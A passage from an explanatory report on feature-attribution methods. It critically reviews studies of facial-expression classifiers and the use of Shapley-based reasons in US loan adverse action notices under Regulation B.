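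TreeSHAP has two versions, one of which uses the marginal rule with a set of reference applicants. The original version needs no reference set. When it reaches a question about an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Lundberg and colleagues presented this as an estimate of the conditional rule, but the two are different. If model A is a tree with questions only about missed payments, the late fee gets zero rather than −10 because the tree never uses it. The choice of version can change the values, so a lender's report of "SHAP values" is incomplete if it doesn't name the version.

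### Accuracy and speed on tables

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares several methods on artificial tables where the columns that mattered were known. Each table had 5,000 rows and 20 columns, of which 14 or 15 were pure noise, and Katakam trained a neural network on each table. The figures below are rank correlations between each method's scores and the true ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The times cover roughly 1,000 test cases.

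| Method | Linear | Sparse non-linear | Interactions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 33 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 14 to 15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.01 |

LIME did well when the classes depended on linear scores, as expected of a method that fits a linear model, and badly otherwise. SHAP did better in the nonlinear cases. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies inputs by gradients after filtering out directions in which the network's slopes were small across the training data, so it would not work on boosted trees. The SHAP variant he used, DeepSHAP, also needs access to the network, because it combines Shapley values with DeepLIFT. LIME was the only method in the comparison that an outside auditor could have used.

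Another problem is how the benchmark defines the true scores. For the two non-linear tables, Katakam computed them as slope times input, using the formula that generated the data rather than the trained network. But the network had fitted all its training labels, including the randomly wrong ones, so it had probably learned to use some of the noise columns. A method that accurately reported this would score lower than one that filtered it out. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well a method finds the columns that matter in the data than of how well it explains what the network did.

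The difference in speed may not matter much to a lender, because 33 seconds for about 1,000 cases is roughly 0.03 seconds per applicant.

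## What do attributions show about facial-expression classifiers?

A facial-expression classifier assigns a class to a photograph or short video of a face. The usual classes are the six expressions that the psychologist Paul Ekman considered universal (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), often with neutral as a seventh. Some datasets contain posed expressions, such as the Extended Cohn-Kanade dataset (CK+), which has 593 video sequences of 123 people aged 18 to 30. Others contain photographs that annotators labelled by eye, such as RAF-DB, which has about 15,000, and AffectNet, which has about 400,000 from the web.

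Attribution maps for facial-expression classifiers can be checked against an outside standard. Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed the Facial Action Coding System, which divides visible facial movement into numbered action units. For example, unit 4 lowers the brow and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A companion codebook, EMFACS, lists the units that typically make up each expression, so researchers can check whether the maps highlight the places where those units act.

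When a map highlights areas that the codebook doesn't link to the expression, the classifier may depend on a spurious cue, such as the background. But the attribution method may have assigned influence to the wrong part of the image, or the codebook may be a poor guide to what separates the classes in that dataset. The map alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### From single maps to an average face

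One map describes one photograph, and raw maps can't usefully be averaged, because the mouth is in a different place in each. Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, dealt with this in three steps:

1. They explained each photograph with LIME, using about 30 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies. They always explained the class that the network had chosen, even if it was wrong.
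2. They located 68 landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, and added 21 points around the edges of the picture. Lines between the points divide the picture into triangles. They stretched each triangle to fit the matching triangle of a standard face, and stretched the LIME map in the same way.
3. They averaged the stretched maps for each expression, pixel by pixel.

They applied this to 12 networks, each trained five times on posed expressions, so 6,000 maps went into the overall average for each expression. They divided each network's average map into "important" and "unimportant" areas, and compared the important area with a mask drawn around the expression's action units. Their main measure was intersection over union, the area both regions share divided by the area either covers.

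| Expression | Action units in the mask | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Brow lowered, upper lids raised, lids tightened, lips tightened | 0.23 |
| Disgust | Nose wrinkled, lip corners lowered | 0.42 |
| Fear | Brows raised and drawn down, upper lids raised, lids tightened, lips stretched, jaw dropped | 0.18 |
| Happiness | Cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up | 0.19 |
| Sadness | Inner brows raised, brow lowered, lip corners lowered | 0.23 |
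| Surprise | Brows raised, upper lids raised, jaw dropped | 0.24 |

The overall mean was 0.25, the score for two regions of equal size that share 40 per cent of their area. Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that the networks' processing has limited similarity to human perception. However, the measurement could account for part of the low score. With about 30 patches per picture, one patch can cover both the corner of the mouth and part of the chin. The codebook also lists every part of the face that moves, whereas a classifier needs only enough evidence to tell six classes apart. The maps for happiness centred on the mouth, which may be enough to identify a smile without the cheeks.

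Chance can also inflate the overlap. Two unrelated regions that each cover 40 per cent of a picture would have an overlap of about 0.25. Higher overlap with the mask did not mean higher accuracy. ResNet50 had the second-highest overlap but was the least accurate network, at 74 per cent against 80 to 84 per cent for the others.

An average face can also fail to match any actual photograph. If a network depends on the brows in half of the angry faces and on the mouth in the other half, the average highlights both. Background cues are especially likely to disappear from the average because they fall in a different place in each picture. A developer who checks only the average could therefore miss the fault that the maps were meant to reveal. *Assessing the Efficacy of Deep Learning Approaches for Facial Expression Recognition* (2024), which applies the procedure to images of people with intellectual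 disabilities, also leaves out negative scores, so its averages omit evidence against a class.

The choice of explanation method can also change the conclusion about how a classifier recognises an expression. *Explainable Facial Expression Recognition for People with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) compares LIME with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. The two methods mostly highlighted the same regions, but for sad faces in one dataset, LIME highlighted the forehead and the area around the nose, while RISE highlighted the eyes.

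Some attribution methods are unsuited to certain networks. Grad-CAM's averaging step, for example, makes sense if the network pools each feature map before classifying. Face-recognition networks do not pool this way, and *FAME* (2026) reports that their Grad-CAM maps look spatially inconsistent as a result. A scattered Grad-CAM map of such a network is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on scattered parts of the face.

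### Relevance outside the expected region

In *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020) compared attribution maps with the expected facial regions one photograph at a time. They trained an 18-layer network to detect eight action units associated with pain, using CK+ and the Actor Study, another dataset of posed expressions. They also tested it on the UNBC-McMaster dataset, which shows people with shoulder pain. For each correct detection, they used layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a map, then measured the share of positive relevance inside a box around where the unit acts.

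The last column below gives the network's F1 score on the pain patients. F1 combines the share of the network's detections that were right with the share of cases it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Action unit | Share in box, Actor Study | Share in box, CK+ | Share in box, pain patients | F1, pain patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, brow lowered | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 6, cheeks raised | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
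| 7, lids tightened | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 9, nose wrinkled | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 10, upper lip raised | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 25, lips parted | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 26, jaw dropped | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 27, mouth stretched | 0.49 | 0.34 | – | – |

Only six of the 23 averages exceed one half. In some photographs where the network correctly detected a lowered brow, relevance was concentrated on the white background in the lower part of the picture. Rieger and colleagues conclude that the network's decisions are unreasonable given what is known about faces, and they suspect biased training data or overfitting.

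Their suspicion may be right, but the shares don't establish it. The measure doesn't account for the size of the box, and a share of 0.5 is high if the box covers a tenth of the picture but no better than chance if it covers half. The relevance given to the white background could also be an artefact, because the basic rule of relevance propagation multiplies by brightness and so can favour a white background over a dark eyebrow. Rieger and colleagues used a more elaborate scheme, so this may not be what happened. A direct check would be to replace the background with grey and see whether the network still detects the lowered brow.

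Relevance outside the box can also come from a real but indirect clue. People in pain often lower the brow and tighten the eyelids together, so a network can learn to infer one movement from the other. It would then fail on someone who only lowers the brow.

The network's weakness on the pain patients is clearer from its F1 scores than from the maps. The F1 score for a lowered brow was 0.68 on the Actor Study and 0.19 on the patients, although the share of relevance inside the box was 0.50 on both. For a wrinkled nose, 69 per cent of the relevance was inside the box, but the F1 score was only 0.09. The shares cover only correct detections, so they may be a poor guide to the cases that the network got wrong.

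### Older faces

Classifiers tend to do worse on older people, and averaged maps seem a natural way to find out why. In *Bridging the gap in FER*, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of network on 257,168 AffectNet photographs and used software to estimate each person's age. They tested the networks on posed photographs of children, adults under 60 and people aged 60 or over. To make the maps, they kept the warping and averaging but replaced LIME with gradient-based saliency maps, which are much faster to compute.

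ConvNeXt, the best of the ordinary networks, had an average F1 score of 0.84 for adults and 0.75 for older people. The biggest difference was on neutral faces, which all three networks often classified as sad or angry when the person was old. Yet the averaged maps differed little between age groups. The clearest differences were in the oldest group, where the nose mattered less for disgust. The forehead also mattered less for sadness and neutral expressions as age increased.

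Gaya-Morey and colleagues note that the maps for neutral, sadness and anger all highlight the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the lips. They suggest that wrinkles and folds in these areas cause the network to misclassify these expressions. That is plausible, but overlapping maps don't prove it, since a network can use the same pixels as evidence for one class and against another. Smoothing the wrinkles in the test photographs and counting the remaining errors would be a better test.

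The maps for happiness also highlighted the forehead, where the codebook lists no movement. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a smooth forehead is evidence against anger and fear. The codebook misses that evidence because it lists only the movements present in a smile.

To reduce the bias, they gave more weight during training to photographs from rare combinations of age and expression. Each photograph's weight was the number of photographs in the smallest combination divided by the number in its own. If the smallest combination had 500 photographs, a photograph from a combination of 50,000 would have a weight of 0.01. ConvNeXt's score rose from 0.753 to 0.814 for older people and from 0.845 to 0.852 for adults, but fell from 0.781 to 0.770 for children.

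Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that a change in the regions the network used was key to this improvement, but their own maps fit that explanation poorly. In older people, the sadness map did change, with more emphasis on the eyebrows and the edges of the mouth. But the largest gain was on neutral faces, and the neutral map stayed largely the same. In a second network, the Swin Transformer, recognition of sadness in older people also improved substantially, while the sadness map hardly changed.

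A sensitivity map can miss a change in how a network uses a facial feature. Suppose a network adds 2 to the logit for anger for each unit of creasing in the forehead, and after retraining it subtracts 2. A map that plots only the size of the slope will be the same before and after retraining. The study is good evidence that weighting helps older people, although all the photographs of older people came from a single dataset, with 114 for each expression except surprise, which had none. It is much weaker evidence about why weighting helps.

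### Choosing landmarks by attribution

Researchers can also use attributions to choose a classifier's inputs. In *An Explainable Fast Deep Neural Network for Emotion Recognition*, Di Luzio, Rosato and Panella (2024) tracked 468 facial landmarks through the videos in CK+ and trained six networks on their coordinates, each to tell one emotion from the rest. They scored the landmarks with Integrated Gradients, using typical videos of the other five emotions as baselines. For each landmark, they added up the absolute scores over all frames and both coordinates, then averaged the totals over the training videos and the baselines. They then retrained the networks on only the 234, 128, 64, 32 or 16 highest-scoring landmarks.

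With the best number of landmarks for each emotion, accuracy rose from 93.4 to 96.4 per cent for disgust and from 94.8 to 97.4 per cent for fear. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points for each of the other four emotions. The test set had 87 videos, so one video accounts for more than a percentage point, and accuracy typically varied by several points between training runs. Choosing the best of five landmark counts after seeing the results also makes a small gain more likely.

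More strikingly, accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 3.3 points with 16 landmarks. But a network that always predicted "no" would be right about 83 per cent of the time, averaged over the six emotions. Many of the 468 landmarks also carry nearly the same information because they lie close together. The reported accuracies compare the selected landmarks only with the full set, so they don't show whether selecting landmarks by attribution works better than choosing them at random.

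The points on the nose and the outline of the face dropped out first, then those around the eyes and cheeks, which left mostly the lips. Di Luzio and colleagues say this matches intuition, particularly for surprise. It matches the codebook less well, since five of the six expressions involve the brows, the eyes or the nose. The mismatch may be due to using coordinates as input, since wrinkling the nose barely changes them. Lips also move much further than eyebrows, so Integrated Gradients can give the lips higher scores even where the network is equally sensitive to both.

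### Training a network to match the expected map

Researchers have also trained classifiers to produce attributions that fall near facial landmarks. In *Privileged Attribution Constrained Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition*, Bonnard, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) added a term to the loss that rewards correlation between an attribution map and an image of blurred dots at 68 facial landmarks. They computed the attribution map by multiplying gradients by activations in a late layer. Applying the constraint to every feature map did not help, so they applied it to the average of half of them and left the rest unconstrained. The network needs landmarks only during training.

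The accuracy of a 50-layer network rose from 88.6 to 89.54 per cent on RAF-DB, with about 29 more of the 3,068 test photographs classified correctly. The gain was much larger on AffectNet, from 62.14 to 65.83 per cent. The improvement seems to come partly from directing the network towards facial features in general, and only partly from the exact landmark positions. When Bonnard and colleagues deliberately moved the landmarks to slightly wrong positions, the network still did better than one trained without the constraint, though by less. They point out that the displaced landmarks still marked useful areas.

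Facial landmarks are the same for every expression. Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2024), in *Guided Interpretable Facial Expression Recognition via Spatial Action Unit Cues*, instead used a different target for each expression, which marks the places where the codebook expects its action units. Their loss is

−log(probability of the true class) + λ × (1 − similarity),

where the similarity is the cosine between the target and the average of a layer's feature maps. It is 1 when the two have the same pattern. The number λ sets how much the match counts.

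| Network and dataset | Accuracy, before → after | Similarity to target, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, RAF-DB | 88.20% → 88.95% | 0.57 → 0.85 |
| ResNet50, AffectNet | 60.88% → 62.37% | 0.64 → 0.82 |
| APViT, RAF-DB | 91.00% → 91.03% | 0.38 → 0.85 |
| APViT, AffectNet | 60.62% → 62.28% | 0.45 → 0.84 |

For APViT, a transformer network, the map changed dramatically on RAF-DB, while the number of photographs classified correctly changed by only one. Belharbi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network found other features that work just as well. Alternatively, the average of the feature maps may have changed more than the decision did. If two feature maps both respond to the brow, but one raises the logit for happy and the other lowers it equally, the average will be high at the brow even though the brow has no net effect on that logit. Class activation maps, which weight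 each feature map by its influence on the class, also moved towards the target, but by less. For ResNet50 on RAF-DB, their similarity to the target rose from 0.55 to 0.70, so some of the change probably did affect the decision.

A bigger problem is that the targets come from the expression label, not the movements in the photograph. If someone smiles without raising the cheeks, the target still marks the cheeks. A network trained this way could learn to produce the textbook map for whichever class it predicts, and the map would look just as convincing when the prediction is wrong.

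Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* how much depends on the expectation being right. Their network estimates how strongly each action unit is present, then predicts the class from those estimates. During training, they remove one unit at a time by setting its estimate to zero. The loss penalises the network if removing an expected unit fails to move the class score in the expected direction, or if removing any other unit changes the score.

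For pain, the expected units came from an established formula that adds up the lowered brow, raised cheeks or tightened lids, wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, and closed eyes. On people not included in the training data, agreement between the units the network used and the formula rose from 0.08 to 0.57. Detection became slightly worse, with the probability that the network ranked a random case of pain above a random case without pain falling from 0.83 to 0.79.

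For emotions, the first list of action units was learned from automatically labelled photographs. The explanations' agreement with this list rose from 0.50 to 0.84, but their agreement with the units active in the faces stayed at 0.24, no better than in a control. With a list based on EMFACS, agreement with the active units reached 0.59. Constraining a network can therefore make its explanations closely fit the researcher's expectation even if that expectation is wrong. After such training, a map that highlights the expected place is not independent evidence that the network works as intended.

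### The label and the emotion

Even an accurate attribution map explains only why the classifier chose a label, not whether the label is right. For example, it may correctly show that a lowered brow led to the label "angry" when the person was squinting at the sun.

Labels in posed datasets record the expression that the person was supposed to make, and those in RAF-DB and AffectNet record annotators' judgements, so the labels seldom record what anyone felt. Xiao (2024), in *Post-hoc and manifold explanations analysis of facial expression*, trained a network on photographs that strangers had rated from 1 to 9 for qualities such as "happy" and "trustworthy". Its predictions for "happy" correlated at 0.91 with the ratings. An attribution map for that network explains a predicted first impression, and the same is true, though less obviously, of maps for most expression classifiers.

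The impression matters more because faces do not reliably reveal emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how people express an emotion varies substantially between cultures and situations, and even between people in the same situation. The same facial movements can accompany different emotions, and a scowl often expresses something other than an emotion. Classifiers can also err when a person is making no expression, as they did with the neutral older faces they labeled sad or angry.

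Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes other emotion-recognition systems as high-risk.

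## What do attributions show about loan-approval models?

US lenders can use attributions to choose which reasons to give a refused loan applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal, which lenders give in a letter called an adverse action notice. Lenders have the same duty when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit.

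### What the law requires of a notice

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of credit history" without giving a number. The lender may also at first tell her only that she has a right to ask for the reasons.

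The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the regulation, once issued guidance on how these rules apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders have the same duty whatever technology they use, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the explanations are accurate. A second CFPB circular (2023) addressed lenders that use AI and pick reasons from the checklist in the bureau's sample forms, even when those reasons don't fit the decision.

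The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The bureau's web page for the 2022 circular doesn't mention the withdrawal, so readers can easily mistake the circular for current guidance.

The withdrawal didn't change lenders' legal duties, because the circulars only interpreted them. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and an appendix to the regulation still states that ticking the closest item on a checklist is not enough if it wasn't the factor the lender used. Enforcement is less certain, because the bureau announced in the withdrawal notice that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require.

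### One refusal, from score to reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way to derive the reasons from a model. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. Their example uses simulated credit-bureau data for 50,000 credit-card customers. They trained a neural network on ten columns to predict default and constrained it so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower the predicted risk. The log-odds here are of default, so a higher number is worse for the applicant, unlike in the earlier loan model.

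The procedure takes one applicant from score to reasons as follows:

1. The model gives her a default probability of 0.294, which is −0.876 in log-odds.
2. The lender refuses anyone above 0.25, or −1.099 in log-odds, so it refuses her.
3. The lender picks a reference that it would approve. Here it is an artificial applicant with the 75th-percentile value in every column and a default probability of 0.016, or −4.117 in log-odds.
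4. Shapley values with this single baseline divide the gap of 3.241 between the two log-odds among the columns.
5. The lender combines columns that measure much the same thing, recomputes the values for the groups, and reports the largest.

| Group | Attributions of single columns | Attribution of the group | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest credit account | 1.928 | 1.925 | 59.4% |
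| Credit inquiries | 1.010 and 0.186 | 1.173 | 36.2% |
| Balances | 0.112 and −0.008 | 0.126 | 3.9% |
| Utilization | 0.001 and 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.5% |
| Missed payments | 0, 0 and 0 | 0 | 0% |

The notice would therefore give a short credit history first and the number of recent inquiries second. (The credit bureau records an inquiry when a lender requests someone's file, usually because that person has applied for credit.)

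Grouping matters more for another applicant in the example, whose default probability is 0.858. Three of her four highest-scoring columns measure missed payments, so a list of four reasons would include nearly the same reason three times. Grouping also prevents some unrealistic combinations, such as many inquiries in the past year but none in the past two years. The group has to be scored as a unit, though, because adding its columns' scores can give a different result. The scores of this applicant's two balance columns add up to −0.173, while the balance group's score is −0.328.

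Nair and colleagues also want predictions to change smoothly with the inputs. They object to tree models because two applicants on either side of a split can be almost identical and still differ by a fixed amount in predicted risk, which they think no lender could justify to the applicant. This objection seems too strong, since any cutoff separates almost identical applicants, even if the underlying score is smooth.

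A more serious difficulty is that the attributions divide up a gap of 3.24, although the first applicant missed the cutoff by only 0.22. Most of that gap is the distance between a borderline applicant and a very safe one.

### Which applicants make a suitable comparison?

The official interpretation of Regulation B gives two example methods for choosing the reasons for a refusal, but requires neither. In the first, the lender computes the average score on each factor among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. The reasons are the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The second method makes the same comparison using the averages of all applicants.

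The two methods can give different reasons even for a linear model. The refused applicant from the start of the report had an income of 0.5, a debt ratio of 1.5 and years employed of −1, and her log-odds of approval were −1.3. The original table compared her with the average applicant, as the second method does, and debt came first. Suppose that applicants who barely pass have an average income of 0.5, debt ratio of 1.2 and years employed of 1.35, which puts them at the cutoff of 0.

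| Feature | Contribution against all applicants | Contribution against borderline approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.4 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | −1.8 | −0.36 |
| Years employed | −0.4 | −0.94 |
| Sum | −1.8 | −1.3 |

Her short work history is now the leading reason. Borderline applicants have nearly as much debt as she does, but they pass because they have been employed longer. Both columns describe the model correctly.

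Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) conclude in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the purpose of the notice supports using a reference close to the cutoff in the bank's procedure. The notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her, and the first official method already uses applicants near the passing mark. Congress also wanted notices to educate applicants, and someone who hopes to qualify next time needs to know where she fell short of passing.

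Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, though their own example doesn't use one. They consider using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, but point out that the model's boundary is an estimate and that a lender may struggle to explain why each customer has a different reference. They also suggest restricting the search to the columns an applicant can change most easily.

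### How the leading reason can change

Many different applicants barely pass, so a reference near the cutoff could be any of them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. It uses boosted trees and compares each refused applicant with 50 approved ones instead of a single artificial profile, then averages the results. Sudjianto also co-wrote the bank's procedure.

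The procedure also replaces related columns, such as card balance, credit limit and utilization, together. An applicant who owes $16,229 on credit cards with a total limit of $30,809 has a utilization of 53 per cent. If the procedure replaced only her utilization with an approved applicant's 27 per cent, the model would score an impossible record, because her balance and limit would still imply 53 per cent.

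Grouping features into a block makes the notice harder to write, because a large attribution to revolving credit (credit cards, for example) doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or high utilization. The blocks also don't rule out unlikely combinations, such as one person's credit cards with another's missed payments.

Sudjianto and Burakov tested the procedure on simulated credit records, for which they knew the true risk of default. The lender refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants, including the one with the $16,229 balance. She also had an account at least 90 days overdue, and her oldest account was more than 24 years old. They compared her with two groups of approved applicants from a narrow band just below the risk cutoff. They drew the first group at random from the band. For the second, they chose the applicants who most often ended up in the same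 leaves of the model's trees as she did, and so were similar to her in the features the model uses.

| | Applicant | Random borderline approvals | Similar borderline approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Mean number of accounts 90 or more days overdue | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Attribution of delinquency | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Attribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
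| Attribution of file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, all six blocks | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When she is compared with the random group, the leading reason is delinquency, meaning missed payments, and revolving credit counts slightly in her favour. Revolving credit becomes the leading reason when she is compared with the similar group, whose members have all missed payments too but use much less of their available credit. Her record, the model and the total gap are practically the same in both comparisons.

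This was an extreme case, chosen because the change was so large. However, the leading reason changed for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. When the true risk formula replaced the model and the comparison group stayed fixed, the leading reason stayed the same for about 93 per cent.

Either group fits the purpose of the notice, since both consist of borderline approvals. The random group is closer to the first official method, which doesn't require similarity. When the comparison group is chosen for similarity, the more closely its members match the refused applicant on a feature, the less that feature can contribute to the gap. A lender that selects its comparison group after seeing the results could therefore avoid an awkward reason without misreporting any numbers. Fixing and recording the selection rule in advance would make this harder.

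With the random comparison, a notice that gave two reasons would name delinquency and then file age, although the applicant's credit history goes back more than 24 years. File age appears because Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built the simulation so that younger files carry less risk at high utilization. The attribution reflects that pattern correctly, but the applicant would almost certainly take "length of credit history" on a notice to mean that hers was too short.

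### Who gets the credit for a joint effect?

Shanklin and colleagues find that the bank's other main choice, using Shapley values to split joint effects equally, remains unsettled. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other inputs.

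| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, though correcting the applicant's credit utilization alone would help her more than correcting either of those. If the credit bureau had recorded her utilization wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Congress also intended these notices to help people find such mistakes.

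Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example, but like occlusion, it would give zero to both of two problems if either one is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule. They argue that a lender needs to justify treating the largest shares of the gap as the principal reasons, and that the shares adding up is not enough to justify it. They leave other parts of the procedure, such as how to combine the comparisons into one rating of a notice, for later work.

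In the EU, the Court of Justice has shown more interest in how changes to the data would affect the result. Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court ruled that data protection law entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have led to a different result may be enough, but sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

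An attribution list doesn't directly provide that kind of explanation. In the example above, the applicant could not infer from a score of 2 for utilization that lower utilization would reduce her log-odds by 4. To find that out, the lender would have to run the model again with the changed value.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. The right is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, but it depends on the system counting as high-risk, so applicants may not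 be able to rely on it before the later date.

### A score contribution is not evidence about default

An analyst at the bank may want to know how much a feature reveals about whether the applicant will repay, which the applicant's notice doesn't cover. Credit analysts have long measured this with weight of evidence, the logarithm of the ratio of a value's frequency among people who defaulted to its frequency among people who did not. Because the weight depends only on that value, a credit utilization of 85 per cent gets the same weight in a 15-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with many.

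The conditional version that Sudjianto and Burakov propose depends on the rest of the file:

conditional evidence of a block = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds of default given the record without that block.

For example, suppose that 10 per cent of people default among those who match the applicant on everything but revolving credit, and 20 per cent among those who match on revolving credit too. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so the evidence is log 2.25, or about 0.81. "Without that block" means averaging over the credit-card use of people who otherwise have the same record, not setting the balance to zero.

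This number can differ from the attribution for two reasons. First, the comparison group is different. For the applicant with the $16,229 balance, the true conditional evidence from revolving credit was 1.05, so her use of credit nearly tripled her odds of default given everything else in her file. But the attribution for revolving credit was −0.07 when she was compared with random borderline approvals, because those applicants used their cards just as heavily.

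Second, features share information. If two columns record the same missed payment, each has zero conditional evidence because the other contains the same information. The model may still use both and add points to the score for each. When two features are informative only in combination, conditional evidence counts their joint information twice, as occlusion does. Shapley averaging makes the evidence add up, but it brings back the shared information. In the simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct effect of installment debt from the true risk formula. The conditional evidence for installment debt fell to zero, but its average Shapley share among refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because people under financial stress tend to have more of this debt outstanding.

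### How well can a lender estimate the evidence?

The simulation had five runs of 300,000 records each, with six blocks of features and a default rate of 8.7 per cent. Sudjianto and Burakov compared two main ways of estimating the risk without a block. Both train a second model on the remaining blocks, either to predict actual defaults or to predict the full model's probabilities. Predicting the probabilities was more accurate, with typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18, against 0.15 to 0.21 for predicting defaults. This is partly because the two models then make similar errors, and subtracting one model's log-odds from the other's cancels them.

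These errors are small for delinquency, where the true evidence had a standard deviation of 0.78 across applicants. For installment debt, the standard deviation was only 0.10 and the error was 0.09, so the estimate was hardly better than assuming zero for everyone. Traditional weight of evidence did much worse on file age. It got the direction right in only 28 per cent of the cases where file age had a material effect, because that effect reverses with utilization. The reversal was built into the simulation, so this result shows that the traditional method can miss such an effect, but not how often it does so in practice. The first model was also almost as accurate as the true risk formula, which favours a method that learns from that model.

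Another problem is that lenders see repayment only for the people they approved. In the simulation, an earlier lending policy had screened out many heavy users of credit. Among refused applicants, evidence computed for the approved population was on average 0.54 higher for revolving credit and 0.74 higher for delinquency. The refused applicants looked worse by comparison because the approved people with otherwise similar records were unusually safe.

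Sudjianto and Burakov then used real credit records from the HELOC (home equity line of credit) dataset, which the credit-scoring company FICO released. A home equity line of credit is a loan secured on a house. After removing empty files, they had 9,443 records with 21 columns grouped into six blocks. Half of the people had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments. The data contain no lending decisions, so they imposed a rule that approved half of the applicants. They repeated the analysis on ten random splits.

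| Block | Leading reason, share of refusals | Mean attribution | Mean conditional evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 39% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Revolving credit | 32% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| File age | 20% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Inquiries | 6% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Number and mix of accounts | 4% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Installment debt | 0% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On average, the two measures agree fairly well for the two most important blocks. They may still disagree for individual applicants, because opposite differences cancel in an average. The true evidence for these applicants is also unknown. The two main ways of estimating it correlated at 0.87 for revolving credit but only 0.35 for installment debt, and even 0.87 is weak support because both estimates depend on the same first model. Each split had only 45 to 76 borderline approvals from which to draw 30 comparison applicants, so these data are poorly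 suited to testing how much the choice of comparison group matters.

In real credit files, the number and mix of accounts can overlap heavily with information elsewhere in the record. Averaged over defaulters and non-defaulters, this group of features scored 0.24 on its own, but only 0.04 once the rest of the record was known.

### Proxies for protected characteristics

The same overlap makes attributions a poor test of discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age, religion and several other characteristics. A lender can easily leave these out of the model, but other columns may act as proxies by carrying much of the same information.

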